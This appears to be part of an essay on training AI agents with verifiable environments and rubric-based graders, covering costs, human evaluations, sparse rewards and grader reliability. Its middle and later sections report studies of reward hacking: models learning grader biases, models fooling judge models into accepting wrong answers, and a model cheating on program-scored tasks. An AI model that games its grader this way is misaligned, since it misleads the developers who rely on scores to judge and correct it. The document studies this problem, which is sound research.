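*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), from Tencent and Fudan University, presents WorkForge, which has 16,665 workspaces where programs check exact facts and a grading model judges the rest. To build the workspaces, experts describe how they do a job, such as grouping pupils' mistakes after a test, and an agent downloads real files that fit it. To compare the two kinds of check, the researchers used them separately and together to select 1,000 example runs for fine-tuning. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the trained model scored 22.1 when they used both checks, 15.6 when they used only the grading model, and 14.9 when they used only programs.

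Fine-tuning on WorkForge's runs, which averaged 32 steps, raised a base model's GDPval score from 45.5 to 73.6. A model that had already learned to follow instructions and use tools improved only from 79.4 to 82.4. As in the mathematics experiments, much of the base model's gain may come from basic habits that leading models have already learned.

These environments are expensive to build. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, report typical prices of $200 to $2,000 per task. A faithful copy of a product such as the messaging program Slack can cost about $300,000. One founder said that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. The founder sells environments and has an interest in making this claim, but it fits the modest transfer in the controlled experiments.

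### What human judges thought

The best test with human judges is about research plans. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract a research goal and ten criteria from each of a set of published papers. A model with 30 billion parameters was then trained to write plans for these goals, and a fixed copy of the same model graded them. The copy's grades could help train an equally capable model because the copy had the criteria, which came from people who had already finished the research.

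In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, 25 machine-learning experts compared a model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each pair, with 45 minutes for each judgement. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and its average mark rose from 7.3 to 7.9 out of 10. The ICML version adds that experts preferred the trained model's plans to those of a much larger model, Grok-4-Thinking, for 59.6% of goals.

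The trained model's plans met the stated requirements better but were less practical. The experts found them more feasible in only 36% of comparisons and clearer to carry out in 44%. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts were judging which research looked promising. Kirgis and colleagues' agents began with reasonable ideas but failed later, when they had to interpret their results.

*RARE* (2026) uses video script writing to test rubrics that change during training. Five doctoral students compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which model had written each script. They preferred the model trained on changing rubrics in 38 pairs and the one trained on fixed rubrics in 13, with no clear winner in the other nine.

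| Experiment | Length of the test task | Baseline | Result after training | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | One medical answer | 31.7% when trained with reference answers | 35.9% with rubrics | A grading model |
| Goel and colleagues | A plan of up to 750 words | The same model before training | Preferred 70% of the time | Machine-learning experts |
| *RARE* | One video script | The same method with fixed rubrics | 38 wins to 13 | Doctoral students |
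| Mehta and colleagues | About 30 turns on Toolathlon | 18.8% | 25.6% | A program |

People judged only the short documents. Programs checked the longer tasks, which were still far shorter than a project that takes a person weeks.

### How models learn the grader's mistakes

A grader's score reflects more than the quality of the work. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a sum:

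$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{bias} + \text{random error}$$

A grader's random errors largely cancel out over thousands of attempts, but its biases don't, because the same feature, such as a confident tone, earns extra points every time. Training rewards any change that raises the score, so the model learns the grader's biases along with the real skill. Once the skill becomes hard to improve, exploiting a bias may be the easiest way to score higher, which is why reward hacking tends to get worse as training continues.

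Ten months after *Rubrics as Rewards*, some of the same researchers at Scale AI measured reward hacking in training with rubrics. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on medical questions, with rewards from GPT-4o-mini, the grader in the earlier study. Every 25 training steps, three much stronger models checked the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. They unanimously rejected 39% of these at first and 65% by the end. One of GPT-4o-mini's common mistakes was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The trained model's score on HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

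With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%. But the rubrics were still a problem. The three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of questions when they compared answers using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78% without it. The trained model's answers covered more points but were longer, less relevant and less accurate.

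Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to the rubrics' weighting, about 90% of which rewarded including something. The Leeds rubric has the same fault, with 80% of its weight on things to include. Someone writing a rubric can easily list what a good report should contain, but not every way it might mislead.

Researchers have proposed several repairs:

- *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds criteria during training when new faults appear, and reports gains of up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics alone.
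- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list.
- *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for faults in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

Goel and colleagues limited the length of the plans and stopped training early. After about 120 steps, scores from a copy of the model kept rising, but scores from a stronger grader didn't, so they used the version from step 100. Stopping early limits the damage but also how much the model can learn.

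Simulated workplaces reduce the problem because a program scores the work, and confident writing doesn't raise the score. Models can still cheat, though, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol did so on tasks scored by a program. The people Barber and Denain interviewed said the most important quality of an environment is that it resists reward hacking.

### How few signals a long project gives

Suppose a developer has a perfect grader and can pay for eight attempts at every task. A thousand mathematics problems that each take a person one hour would produce 8,000 grades. One project that takes a person a thousand hours is the same amount of work but would produce only eight. GRPO would therefore have a thousand groups of attempts to train on from the problems, but only one from the project.

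The difference is even larger if the project is hard. If the model solves each mathematics problem a quarter of the time, about 900 of the thousand groups will contain both successes and failures. If it completes the project once in a hundred attempts, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts will fail and the developer will learn nothing from 8,000 hours' worth of work.

Interim goals would help, because 100 of them would give the project 800 verdicts instead of eight. But somebody has to decide in advance what counts as progress, and in research this is often unknown. Goel and colleagues' model would learn little about when to abandon a plan from a rubric that rewarded it for making a thorough one.

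Long attempts also cost more to generate. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* gives an example with 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens:

$$64 \times 0.5 \times \$15 = \$480$$

If the developer uses the task in five training runs, the total is $2,400. Mechanize sells expensive environments, and a laboratory's own computing costs may be well below public prices, but the cost grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A project that needed a thousand times as many tokens would cost $480,000 for one group of 64 attempts. Laboratories can't easily save money by making fewer attempts at hard tasks, since several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, all 64 attempts would fail 27% of the time.

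Money can't solve the remaining problems when the work happens outside a computer. As with a hiring decision, the retailer may need a year to see the effect of leaving Leeds, and it can't go back and try staying instead. Goel and colleagues had experts judge plans partly because running the experiments would have been slow and expensive, and they consider accurate simulation infeasible in fields such as medicine.

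### Whether graders improve along with the models

Optimists can reply that these graders are language models too, so they'll get better as models do. Good evidence supports part of this. *Open Rubric System* (2026) scored 93.3 on JudgeBench, a test of how reliably models judge answers, compared with 82.0 for the best earlier system it lists. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the weaker grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the stronger one.

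But a grader that does well on a fixed set of answers may do worse when another model is trained to produce answers it accepts. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested this on GSM8K, where the correct answers are known. The graders saw each problem and solution but not the correct answer. When a grader with 1.5 billion parameters was used to train a model a third of its size, the share of the model's answers it accepted rose from 68% to nearly 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%.

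A 7-billion-parameter grader from the same family did much better, but the small model's accuracy still ended where it had started. A larger model gained 5.4 percentage points when Wang trained it with rewards based on the true answers, but showed no clear gain when trained with the graders' rewards. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted one wrong solution that was correct until the last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

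Size alone didn't determine how easily a grader was fooled. Late in training, graders with 7 to 8 billion parameters from three developers accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of the small model's wrong answers. All these models are tiny by current standards, and a leading model would rarely miss a wrong sum in a school problem. But *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that a model with 8 billion parameters could learn to fool much stronger graders, including GPT-4.1. Training with graders that reasoned before judging produced better models, but those graders could be fooled too.

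The optimists' reply also depends on graders staying ahead of the models they train. A developer can use a larger model to grade a smaller one during training, but no stronger model exists to grade the strongest one. Goel and colleagues got around this by giving the grader a rubric from a finished paper, which works only for questions that people have already answered.
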